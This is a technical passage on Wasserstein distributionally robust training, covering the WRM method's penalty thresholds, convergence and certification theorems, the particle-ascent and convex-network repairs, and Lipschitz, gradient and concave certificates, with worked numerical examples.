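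$$\ell(x') \le \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)^\top (x' - x) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

The squared distance from the data point $x_0$ rises above its own tangent plane by exactly $\|x' - x\|_2^2$, as one sees by expanding the square. Multiplying this by $\gamma$ and subtracting it from the first line gives, for $g(x) = \ell(x) - \gamma\|x - x_0\|_2^2$,

$$g(x') \le g(x) + \nabla g(x)^\top (x' - x) - \bigl(\gamma - \tfrac{L}{2}\bigr)\|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

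If $\gamma > L/2$, then $g$ is strongly concave, meaning that it falls below each of its tangent planes by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the point of tangency. The tangent plane at a peak is horizontal, so every other point is lower and $g$ has no second peak.

The literature gives two thresholds for $\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues require $\gamma > L$, whereas *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) requires $\gamma > L/2$. Both are correct because they apply to different costs. The first covers any cost that is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it rises above its tangent planes by at least half the squared distance. The second is for the squared distance, which rises above its tangent planes by twice that amount, so half the value of $\gamma$ is enough. In the linear regression example, the gradient of the squared error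 changes at a rate of up to $L = 2\|\theta\|^2$, so $L/2$ is $\|\theta\|^2$, the value of $\gamma$ at which the surrogate became infinite.

The same threshold governs how fast the search converges. With a step size of $1/(2\gamma)$, gradient ascent takes the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_0 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\nabla \ell(x_k).$$

Since the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance, each step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most $L/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma = L$, the error at least halves with each step, so 15 steps reduce it by a factor of more than 30,000. At $\gamma = 0.55L$, just above the threshold, 15 steps can still leave 24% of the initial error. In the regression example with $\gamma = 4$ and $L = 2$, the distance moved goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328, converging to $1/3$.

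The cost has to curve in every direction, which the squared maximum norm does not do. If a perturbation is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the adversary can raise the second entry to 0.3 without increasing the penalty, so the penalty does not offset the loss's curvature in that direction. Sinha and colleagues therefore have no convergence guarantee for this cost and offer only a heuristic search.

### Why ReLU networks fall outside the result

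A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so a loss built from ReLUs generally has no finite $L$. For example, two ReLUs can form the loss $|x|$. With the data point at 0, the adversary maximises $|x| - \gamma x^2$, which has two peaks at $\pm 1/(2\gamma)$ that move closer together as $\gamma$ increases but never merge.

In a large ReLU network such corners make the search NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Sinha and colleagues prove this for perturbations confined to a box, using an argument they credit to Katz and colleagues that a fast solver could also decide whether an arbitrary logical formula can be made true. They cite the same proof for the penalised problem, which has no box. The conclusion still holds, but the proof needs one more step. A ReLU network can clip its inputs to the box itself, and multiplying its output by a large constant makes the penalty for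 any move inside the box negligible. A fast solver for the penalised problem would therefore decide the same formulas. The result concerns the worst possible weights, and the search may be easier for a particular trained network.

The exponential linear unit (ELU) has no jump in its slope. It returns $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z - 1$ otherwise, so its slope rises gradually to 1 at $z = 0$ and stays at 1 from there. The slope changes at a rate of at most 1, and a network of ELUs with fixed weights has a finite $L$. So does a network of the older sigmoid units.

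Smooth units ensure that the search is easy above some finite $\gamma$, but they do not eliminate the difficulty. With large enough weights, they can approximate the corner of a ReLU arbitrarily closely, and $L$ grows as the approximation improves.

### The training algorithm

Sinha and colleagues call their training method WRM. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training example $(x_0, y_0)$ at random.
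2. Starting from $x_0$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \gamma\|x - x_0\|_2^2$ to find an approximate maximiser $\hat x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights at the altered input, $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; (\hat x, y_0))$.
4. Move the weights a short step against this gradient.

A change in the weights also moves the maximiser, but the third step leaves out that movement. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, at a peak, a small move of the input does not change the objective to first order. The penalty does not depend on the weights, so its gradient with respect to them is zero.

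A one-dimensional regression illustrates that the surrogate's derivative equals the ordinary derivative of the loss at the altered input. Let $x_0 = 0$, $y_0 = 1$, $\theta = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$. The surrogate is $4/(4 - \theta^2)$, and its derivative at $\theta = 1$ is $8/9$. The algorithm moves the input to $-1/3$, where the residual is $4/3$ and the ordinary derivative is $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac43 = 8/9$. At the unaltered input, the ordinary derivative is zero, so ordinary training would leave $\theta$ unchanged, while WRM reduces it and makes the model less sensitive to its input.

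Strong concavity also makes the surrogate smooth in $\theta$, because there is only one peak and the maximiser moves smoothly as the weights change. If there are instead two peaks of nearly equal height, a tiny change in the weights can make the maximiser jump from one to the other, and the gradient of the surrogate then jumps too.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Let $F(\theta)$ be the average surrogate over the data distribution, and suppose that every search ends within $\epsilon$ of the true maximum. For $\gamma > L$ and a suitable fixed step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates

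$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{\gamma - L}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most $F$ can fall from its starting value, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients from single examples, and $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the input moves. $L_\phi$ is the smoothness constant of the surrogate with respect to the weights.

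The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many updates. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges at the same rate on a smooth non-convex loss. Here too, a small gradient means only that training has reached a nearly flat part of $F$, not necessarily its minimum. If the loss is convex in the weights, the method converges to the minimum at the same rate.

The second term doesn't depend on $T$, so longer training cannot make up for an inaccurate search. A few more ascent steps can make the search more accurate, since at $\gamma = L$ each step cuts the bound on $\epsilon$ to about a quarter of its previous value. Both terms grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards $L$.

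The theorem assumes that a single $L$ holds for all possible weights. Even linear regression does not meet this assumption, because its $L$ is $2\|\theta\|^2$, which grows with the weights. In practice, the theorem can apply only while the weights stay in a region where $L$ remains below $\gamma$.

### Where the extra training time goes

The figure of five to ten times the duration of ordinary training comes from a simple TensorFlow implementation with 15 ascent steps per example. Ordinary training passes each example forwards through the network, then works backwards to get gradients for the activations and the weights. If these three calculations take about equally long, an ordinary update takes three units of time. An ascent step takes two, because it needs no weight gradients. A WRM update then takes $15 \times 2 + 3 = 33$ units, or 11 times as long. Loading data and other fixed work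 lower the ratio somewhat.

Adversarial training with 15 attack steps takes the same amount of computation, which is why Sinha and colleagues report matching run times. The two searches differ only in how they keep the input near the data point. Projected ascent moves it back into a ball after every step, while penalised ascent subtracts a penalty. In a newer comparison, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Penalised ascent took twice as long as projected ascent, although both used 20 steps and the same rule for choosing step sizes.

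### What a check at the data points shows

Since $L$ is hard to compute for a deep network, Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate test. For each training example, the test computes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This eigenvalue is the sharpest upward curvature in any direction. If it is below $2\gamma$, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave at that point.

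On MNIST, the main penalty was 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. The WRM paper reports that the inner maximisation was strongly concave at this penalty for 98% of the training data. At half that penalty, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. The paper acknowledges that WRM then becomes a heuristic like its competitors.

Even the better result violates the theorem's premise. About 2% of the examples had an eigenvalue of $2\gamma$ or more, and a single one is enough to prove that $L$ is at least $2\gamma$. The theorem does not cover training in which a few searches go wrong.

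The other 98% are not safe either, because the Hessian at a data point gives the curvature only where the search begins. Take the linear classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ and a data point with margin 3. If the input moves a distance $t$ in the worst direction, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-3 + 5t})$. Its curvature is $25p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. At the data point, $p$ is 0.953 and the curvature is 1.13, so the check passes for any $\gamma$ above 0.56. At the decision boundary, 0.6 away, $p$ is 0.5 and the curvature reaches its maximum, $L = 6.25$, so $\gamma$ must exceed 3.125 for a guarantee.

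| Penalty $\gamma$ | Check at the data point | $\gamma > L/2$ | Distance moved by ascent | Value found | True surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | passes | yes | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 2 | passes | no | 0.091 | 0.059 | 0.169 |
| 1 | passes | no | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

At $\gamma = 2$ the objective has two peaks. Ascent from the data point stops at the nearer one, but the higher one lies 1.19 away, on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The search therefore misses an input that the classifier gets wrong, and returns about a third of the true surrogate value. At $\gamma = 1$ the objective is still not concave, but the nearer peak has vanished and ascent finds the right answer, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for ascent to succeed.

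The example is realistic. Cross-entropy is flattest where a classifier is confident, and training makes the classifier confident on most of the training data. The curvature at those points will therefore often be lower than the curvature between them and the decision boundary.

If the slope of the loss never exceeds $K$, every peak lies within $K/(2\gamma)$ of the data point, so the check only has to cover a bounded region. Extending it to that region requires a limit on how fast the Hessian can change. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives a computable limit, and *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the Hessian over a whole set of inputs. Both need a continuous second derivative, but the ELU's second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, so neither covers the networks in the MNIST experiments. *Compositional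 Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) requires only a gradient that changes at a bounded rate.

### Is a safe penalty too high to be useful?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that the condition on $\gamma$ defeats the purpose of the method. Nobody knows how to compute $L$ for a large network. Even the steepest slope of a network, a simpler quantity, is NP-hard to compute, and they cite upper bounds on it of around a million for the image network AlexNet. Bounds on $L$ involve second derivatives and are usually no better. If one sets $\gamma$ above such a bound to be safe, the adversary can hardly move, and the robust loss becomes almost the same as the ordinary one.

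If the slope of the loss is at most $K$, moving the input a distance $t$ raises the penalised loss by at most $Kt - \gamma t^2$, so the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $K^2/(4\gamma)$. If $K$ is 10 and the best available bound on $L$ is a million, then $\gamma$ must be 500,000, no input moves further than 0.00001, and the gap between the two losses is at most 0.00005. The linear classifier has a milder form of the problem even though $L$ is known exactly. At $\gamma = 3.2$ the input covers less than a tenth of the distance to the decision boundary, and the loss rises only from 0.049 to 0.061.

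These are two separate complaints. One is that the known bounds on $L$ are far too high, and the other is that the true $L$ is already too high for a useful adversary. Better bounds could fix only the first. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues assert both, saying that reasonable penalties in practice are well below $L$. The AlexNet figure supports only the first complaint, and only indirectly, because it is an upper bound on a different constant.

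Sinha and colleagues claim only small to moderate robustness. They describe their guarantees as covering imperceptible changes and call efficient certified training against large ones an open question. $L$ also depends on the trained network, not just on the task. WRM penalises steep networks, and their MNIST network trained this way had much smaller gradients near the data than networks trained with the competing methods. If curvature falls as well, the inner maximisation stays easy at a lower $\gamma$.

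The mathematics is not in dispute, but it is unclear whether the safe range of $\gamma$ includes attacks that people worry about. On MNIST the method worked near the edge of that range, with 2% of the examples outside it. For a network like ResNet-18, no one has yet shown that the range is practical.

### Multi-start particle ascent

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues accept a low $\gamma$ and try to improve the search. They first show that, for a loss convex in the weights, training ends with an average surrogate that exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a $1/\sqrt T$ term plus the average amount by which the searches fell short. This bound holds for every $\gamma$, but the shortfall is usually impossible to measure.

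Their main idea is that the searches for different examples are related, because they share one loss and differ only in where the penalty is centred. Suppose every example in a batch has moved to its best destination, and two examples with the same label could swap destinations and reduce the total squared distance. The swap would leave the total loss unchanged, because the altered inputs would be the same as before, but it would reduce the total penalty. The original destinations therefore cannot have been the best. The same argument applies to exchanges among any number of examples. A map is called cyclically monotone if no such exchange can reduce the total squared distance. If the inputs are single numbers, this means that the map keeps them in order.

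Plain gradient ascent, run separately from each example, always keeps the order in one dimension if the steps are small enough, but it can fail in two dimensions. The paper's counterexample is a loss with a peak of height 200 near $(6, 2)$ and one of height 500 near $(-6, -2)$. $L$ is about 1,000 here, so the penalty $\gamma = 3$ is far too low for any guarantee. From $(-1, 1)$, ascent climbs the lower peak and stops at $(2.17, 1.98)$. From $(1, -1)$, it climbs the higher one and stops at $(-3.96, -2.00)$. The squared distances add up to 36.6, and swapping the destinations would reduce this to 28.0.

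The best correction is to send both examples to the higher peak rather than swap their destinations. After the penalty, the first example gets a value of 126 at its own destination and would get 415 at the other.

Multi-start particle ascent uses this kind of information. It starts with the unaltered examples of a batch as a pool of candidate points, and then works in rounds:

1. Each example looks up the loss at every point in the pool, subtracts its own penalty for going there, and takes the best point.
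2. From that point it runs a fixed number of ascent steps on its own objective.
3. The points reached form the new pool.

After the last round, the method chooses a point for each example once more and updates the weights at the chosen points, as in WRM. In the two-peak case, the first choice moves both examples to $(1, -1)$, because the loss there is 86, compared with 34 at $(-1, 1)$, and the penalty for moving the first example is only 24. Both examples then climb the higher peak.

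When plain ascent fails, training can stop altogether. The paper shows this with a small training problem, built from the same loss, in which the two gradients found by plain ascent cancel exactly, so the weight stays at its starting value even though that value is not optimal. With the exchange of points, the gradient is positive and training proceeds.

Two theorems support the method. If each ascent runs to convergence and the loss is smooth and analytic (which allows sigmoid units but not ReLUs or ELUs), the points stop changing after finitely many rounds. At that stage, no example could reach a higher value through a small move or by taking another example's point. There may still be a higher peak that no point in the batch has reached.

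The second theorem concerns the true maximum and holds for every positive $\gamma$. If the data come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, the average shortfall is below any chosen tolerance with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. This is because a large enough batch has an example close to each of the best destinations, and the others can move to it. But the batch required grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Even for normally distributed data, the bound on the batch size scales as the tolerance to the power of $-m/2$ for $m$ inputs. With the 784 pixels of MNIST, making the tolerance ten times smaller raises this bound by a factor of $10^{392}$. The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 256 images, each with 3,072 numbers, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee there.

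In a small batch the exchange can even hurt, because an example may move to a point that starts higher but leads to a lower maximum. Running the ascent before the first exchange would prevent this, but *Robust surrogate losses* reports that this order gave worse results overall, and the second theorem no longer applies to it.

The exchange may matter little for images. If every image moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the batch, each altered image stays closest to its own original, and no swap can reduce the total squared distance. Two photographs usually differ by far more than an adversarial change. On CIFAR-10, with $\gamma = 30$, plain ascent wasted an average of 0.0008 in squared distance, which is 0.024 of surrogate loss after multiplying by the penalty. Multi-start ascent took 2.7 times as long to train. It also used 30 steps per image where plain ascent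 used 20, so part of its better accuracy may come from the longer search.

### Transport maps from convex networks

The second repair replaces the separate searches with one function $T$ that maps any input to its altered version. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes a similar approach that first moves a set of sample points and then fits a neural network to the result. An ordinary network fitted this way need not be cyclically monotone. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or, at corners, one of its subgradients), so constructing $T$ as such a gradient ensures the property. In one dimension, for example, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so it preserves order.

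Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore train an input-convex neural network, whose output is always a convex function of its input. Its activation functions are convex and nondecreasing, and the weights between hidden layers are exponentials of the trained parameters, which keeps them positive. The map $T$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. For each batch, the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the parameters of $T$ to raise the average of the loss minus the penalty. It then applies $T$ to the batch and updates the classifier on the altered inputs. $T$ starts close to the identity, so the first altered inputs are near the data. Unlike the points found by multi-start ascent, $T$ also works on inputs outside the batch.

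The construction guarantees only cyclical monotonicity. The identity map satisfies this condition because it is the gradient of the convex function $\tfrac12\|x\|_2^2$, but it leaves every input unchanged. Input-convex networks can approximate any well-behaved convex function on a bounded region, but gradient steps may not find the right one because the search over the parameters of $T$ also has local maxima. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this method gave the highest accuracy under attack and took about three times as long as plain penalised ascent.

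When $\gamma$ is below the threshold, neither method can certify the network it trains, because a better search only raises a lower bound on the surrogate.

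## The certificate and the premises it rests on

Averaging the robust surrogate over any distribution gives a bound on the worst average loss near that distribution. The distribution that matters is the one future inputs come from, but only a finite sample of it is available. Sinha and colleagues therefore average the surrogate over the training examples and add a term for the sampling error.

### The guarantee

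Call the true distribution $P_0$. Suppose that the $n$ training examples are independent draws from it, and that the absolute value of the loss never exceeds $M_\ell$. For any chosen $t > 0$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i) + \epsilon_n(t).$$

The inequality holds for all weights $\theta$, radii $\rho$ and penalties $\gamma$ at once. It must cover all weights because training chooses them using the data, and a bound for one network fixed in advance would not cover the trained network. At $t = 3$, the inequality fails for at most 5% of random draws of the training set.

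The first two terms on the right come from duality and involve no statistics. The error term $\epsilon_n(t)$ accounts for the difference between the surrogate's average on the sample and its average over $P_0$.

### Achieved robustness

For a fixed $\gamma$, the first two terms form a straight line in $\rho$ with slope $\gamma$. The worst average loss in a ball around the training data is a concave curve that never rises above this line. The two meet at the achieved robustness

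$$\hat\rho = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(z_i^\star, z_i),$$

where $z_i^\star$ is the adversary's best move from example $i$ at penalty $\gamma$. These moves use a budget of exactly $\hat\rho$. The surrogate is the loss after the move minus the price paid, so adding back the average price $\gamma\hat\rho$ gives the average loss that the adversary really causes. The bound at $\hat\rho$ is therefore a loss that some distribution in the ball attains.

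In the linear regression example with a mean squared error of 1, a weight vector of length 1 and $\gamma = 4$, the achieved robustness is $1/9$. The bound is $4\rho + 4/3$, and the true worst case is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$.

| Radius $\rho$ | Bound at $\gamma = 4$ | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 1/9 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 4.00 |

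Changing the penalty changes the radius at which the bound is tight. At $\rho = 1$, recomputing the surrogate with $\gamma = 2$ gives exactly 4. For a deep network, this is reliable only for moving to smaller radii, which need a higher penalty and so make the search easier. Larger radii need a lower penalty, and the search may fail when the penalty is below $L/2$. Beyond the radius achieved at the lowest safe penalty, the only bound left is the one that grows linearly with the radius.

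The name "achieved robustness" can mislead, because a high value does not mean the model is robust. If the squared length of the weight vector doubles to 2 while the mean squared error stays at 1, $\hat\rho$ at $\gamma = 4$ rises from 0.11 to 0.5. The model has become more sensitive, so longer moves now increase the loss enough to outweigh the adversary's penalty. Sinha and colleagues treat a small average distance at a given penalty as evidence of a stable network.

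### A bounded loss and the right kind of shift

Squared error is unbounded, so the regression example illustrates only the duality part of the theorem. Cross-entropy is also unbounded in general, but it is bounded when the inputs and weights are. For a linear classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ and inputs between 0 and 1, the highest possible loss is $\ln(1+e^7)$, or about 7. The error term scales with this maximum, even if the average loss is 0.05.

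The theorem also assumes that the shifted distribution lies within $\rho$ of the true distribution $P_0$, which no computation on the training data can confirm. When changing a label counts as an infinite distance, this assumption rules out any change in class proportions as well as mislabelled pictures, because transport cannot move probability from one class to another. For example, if 3s make up 10% of the digits in the true distribution and 12% in use, the two distributions are infinitely far apart, and the certificate does not apply however large $\rho$ is.

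### A search that finds the true maximum

The certificate is an upper bound only if $\phi_\gamma$ is the true supremum. A search that stops at a local maximum that is not global underestimates $\phi_\gamma$, and the certificate may then fall below the loss it is supposed to bound.

For the linear classifier with one data point at margin 3 and $\gamma = 2$, gradient ascent found 0.059 instead of the true maximum of 0.169. At $\rho = 0.25$ the certificate should be $0.5 + 0.169 = 0.669$. The failed search gives 0.559, which is below the true worst case of 0.579, and the output contains no sign of the error.

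The premise only has to hold for the final computation, so a network trained with poor searches can still get a valid certificate if someone solves the searches properly afterwards. Even these later searches need not be exact. When the penalised loss $g$ is strongly concave, its value at any point is at most $\|\nabla g\|_2^2/(4\gamma - 2L)$ below its maximum, where $\nabla g$ is the gradient at that point. With $\gamma = 4$, $L = 2$ and a gradient of length 0.01, the shortfall is below 0.00001 and can be added to the bound.

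On MNIST, about 2% of the training examples failed the concavity check at the main penalty. If only those searches were unreliable, one could replace their surrogate values with the highest possible loss. With a maximum loss of 7, this would add at most 0.14 to the average. But the check tests concavity only at the data points, so the other 98% need a stronger argument too.

### Enough data for the error term

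For a network with $d$ weights, the main part of $\epsilon_n(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Its other factors depend on the highest loss, how fast the loss changes with the weights, and numerical constants that the theorem doesn't specify. With a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 4.1, while a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3. Unless the other factors are small, the guaranteed upper bound on the trained network's loss is therefore higher than the loss from guessing.

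The term is so large because it covers every network with the same architecture, including those that fit noise and that training would never produce. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "may be too large" for use in security-critical applications.

The paper's plots omit the certificate's error term, so they don't show the guaranteed bound. One plot is for a small network with ELU units that separates points in the plane by their distance from the origin, and the other is for MNIST. In both, the first two terms of the certificate stay above the worst-case loss measured on test data and nearly equal it near $\hat\rho$. This suggests that the actual sampling error was far smaller than the theorem allows for. But the plots cover only two networks, and the measured loss comes from searches, so it may understate the true worst case at low penalties.

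### A certificate for a given test set

Duality holds for any distribution, including one that gives equal weight to the examples of a test set. Let $R_{\text{test}}(\rho)$ be the worst average loss over the ball of radius $\rho$ around this test distribution. For $m$ test examples, Sinha and colleagues obtain

$$R_{\text{test}}(\rho) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_j^{\text{test}}).$$

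The bound has no error term and does not depend on the number of weights or the size of the training set. It also covers an attacker who may move each test input by at most $\sqrt\rho$. It still requires true maxima and a label for each example, and the label for a new input may be a guess.

The test-set version doesn't cover inputs outside the test set, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, recovers much of that coverage. Suppose that the network and $\gamma$ are fixed before anyone looks at the test data, and that the loss lies between 0 and $M_\ell$. The surrogate then lies in the same range, and with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$ its average over $P_0$ exceeds the test average by at most $M_\ell\sqrt{t/(2m)}$. For $M_\ell = 7$, 10,000 test images and $t = 3$, this is 0.09. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, because it covers one network instead of every network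 in the class. For a finished network, this guarantee is much more useful than the theorem about the training set.

### Does robustness in training carry over to new data?

A second theorem shows that $\hat\rho$, the average transport cost of the adversary's moves on the training examples, differs from the same average over $P_0$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for all weights at once.

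The proof requires $\gamma > L$, which ensures that the penalised loss has a single peak. Changing the weights moves this peak by at most $L_{x\theta}/(\gamma - L)$ times the size of the change, where $L_{x\theta}$ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. Networks with similar weights therefore have similar adversarial examples. This lets the proof use a finite collection of representative networks in place of all of them, but the argument fails if the loss has several peaks.

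The result rules out one failure, in which the adversary has to stay close to the training inputs but can gain by moving far from new ones. It doesn't bound the loss on new inputs; the first theorem does that. Like the first theorem, this result is weak when the network has more weights than training examples. The difference it allows can then exceed any plausible value of $\hat\rho$.

### Why the ball need not contain the truth

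Statisticians usually choose the radius of a Wasserstein ball so that the worst loss near the training data is at least the ordinary loss on new, unattacked data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions as the sample grows, because their ball has to contain the true distribution. The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that this curse of dimensionality is unavoidable if the ball must contain the true distribution, but that the guarantee can hold even if it doesn't.

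A linear loss $w^\top x$ shows why, since its average depends only on the mean of the data. The sample mean typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so a ball with a radius of that order contains some distribution with the right mean, and hence the right average loss, even if it doesn't contain the true distribution.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) extended this rate to general losses. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, the robust loss on the training data bounds the true loss for all models at once, apart from a remainder of order $1/n$. Earlier results at this rate covered only special models, or held only as the sample size went to infinity.

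Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remainder. They object that the guarantee of Sinha and colleagues comes with "non-negligible error terms". Their proof accounts for the sampling error by reducing the radius $\rho$. If the average surrogate at penalty $\gamma$ is off by $e$, then reducing the radius by $e/\gamma$ lowers $\gamma\rho$ by the same amount. This works as long as the optimal $\gamma$ stays well above zero, and much of the proof shows that it does.

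Their theorem shows that the robust training loss at radius $r$ is at least the true loss under every shift whose squared Wasserstein distance is at most $r(r - r_n)$, where $r_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $r = 0.1$ and $r_n = 0.02$, the guarantee covers shifts up to a Wasserstein distance of about 0.089. The guarantee is "exact" in that it adds no error term to the loss, but it still depends on the sample size through $r_n$.

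The radius also has an upper limit, about half of a critical radius. At the critical radius, for some model, the adversary can move all the data to the inputs where that model's loss is highest. That model's robust loss then equals its maximum loss and no longer depends on the data.

Azizian and colleagues also study a regularised version, which replaces the supremum in the surrogate with a soft maximum. This soft maximum is the logarithm of an average of exponentials over Gaussian perturbations of the input. The regularised version needs fewer assumptions about the loss, but its bound covers the loss on slightly noisy inputs instead of the original ones. The average can be estimated by sampling, without any search, but in many dimensions the largest terms may come from perturbations that a sample rarely contains.

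Both of their results require twice-differentiable losses, which excludes ReLU networks. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, dropped this condition and allowed any continuous transport cost. Because the cost must be finite, changing a label adds $\kappa$ to it instead of being impossible, so the ball can include distributions with different class proportions.

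Le and Malick also state all their constants, so we can calculate how much data the theorem requires. If the highest loss, the critical radius, the lower limit on the penalty and the measure of the model class's richness are all 1, the theorem applies at 95% confidence only above about 2.6 million examples. The richness measure grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need far more.

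The second premise still fails for ReLU networks, even though the statistical results now cover them. The theorem bounds the true loss by the exact robust loss, and computing that loss requires the inner maximum, which is NP-hard to find in general.

### Guarantees for a fixed attacker

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies adversarial training, where the radius stays fixed as the data grow. It shows that the lowest achievable robust loss on the training data is neither much higher nor much lower than the lowest achievable over $P_0$, and that a model that nearly minimizes robust loss on the training data also nearly minimizes it over $P_0$. The loss must be bounded and have a limited slope, but it may have corners.

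Their error terms don't depend on the radius, whereas Lee and Raginsky's bound for squared distance has a term proportional to one over the radius. A radius of 0.01 multiplies that term by 100. This is awkward for a theory of small perturbations, because a weaker attacker should make the problem easier.

The new theorems also cover costs that are zero within a distance $\delta$ and rise gradually beyond it. Under such a cost, the adversary can move an input freely inside a ball and leaves it only to reach an especially damaging input. Another extension lets the adversary change the weights of the examples before moving them. For classification problems, the theorems therefore now cover changes in class proportions, even if relabelling remains impossible.

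The bound in the first theorem is vacuous for large networks. The part of the error that depends on the confidence level is small, about 0.025 for 60,000 examples, a highest loss of 5 and 95% confidence. The part that depends on the model class contains the factor $12/\sqrt n$ times an integral that grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of weights. For a million weights and the same 60,000 examples, $12\sqrt{d/n}$ is 49. Standard bounds for ordinary training have the same rate and the same problem with large networks.

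### Lipschitz and gradient certificates

Some certificates avoid the inner maximisation. The simplest uses the loss's Lipschitz constant $K$, which is its steepest slope. If inputs move by at most $\sqrt\rho$ on average, the average loss rises by at most $K\sqrt\rho$. The bound holds at every radius, but it treats the loss as if its slope were $K$ everywhere.

A gradient certificate replaces $K$ with $G$, the root mean square of the gradient lengths at the data points. Gao shows that for a smooth loss the true increase differs from $G\sqrt\rho$ by at most $L\rho$. The estimate $G\sqrt\rho$ alone can be too low. The inequality that bounds a smooth loss by its tangent plane supplies a valid version:

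$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\widehat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i) + G\sqrt\rho + \frac L2\rho.$$

This certifies a network without running a search and needs only one gradient per example and a bound on $L$. In the regression example, $G$ and $L$ are both 2, so the right-hand side is $1 + 2\sqrt\rho + \rho$, which is exactly the worst case. The surrogate can improve on this formula because it uses the actual shape of the loss around each example.

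The linear classifier with one data point at margin 3 shows how much the methods differ. Here $K = 5$, $G = 0.237$, $L = 6.25$, and the ordinary loss is 0.049.

| Method | $\sqrt\rho = 0.05$ | $\sqrt\rho = 0.5$ | Upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.062 | 0.579 | yes |
| Gradient only | 0.060 | 0.167 | no |
| Gradient and curvature | 0.068 | 0.948 | yes |
| Surrogate at $\gamma = 3.2$ | 0.062 | 0.854 | yes |
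| Lipschitz | 0.299 | 2.549 | yes |

At the small radius, the surrogate with a safe penalty is almost exact, while the Lipschitz bound is nearly five times too high. At the larger radius, the gradient estimate misses most of the increase in loss, because the loss is flat at the data point and steep near the decision boundary. The surrogate is still a valid bound at this radius, but it is almost 50% too high.

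### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) proposes a bound that needs neither smoothness nor a Lipschitz constant. For each data point, a rate function gives the largest rise in loss within distance $s$ of that point. Taking the highest rate among all data points at each $s$ gives a single curve. For squared distance, the bound plots this curve against $s^2$ and uses its least concave majorant, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The majorant's height at $\rho$ bounds the rise in average loss over the whole ball.

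The proof has two steps. Mass that moves a distance $s$ under any transport plan gains at most the height of the string at $s^2$. Because the string is concave, the average of these heights is at most its height at the average squared distance, and the average squared distance is at most $\rho$.

A matching lower bound comes from an adversary who leaves part of each example's mass in place and moves the rest as far as the budget allows. For the linear classifier at $\sqrt\rho = 0.5$, the lower bound is 0.571 and the upper bound equals the true value, 0.579.

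The method also gives a finite bound where a Lipschitz certificate is infinite, as it is for the square root of the absolute error, which is infinitely steep at zero. If a linear model with a weight vector of length 1 fits its data perfectly, and inputs move by at most 0.01 on average, the concave certificate limits the rise in this loss to 0.1.

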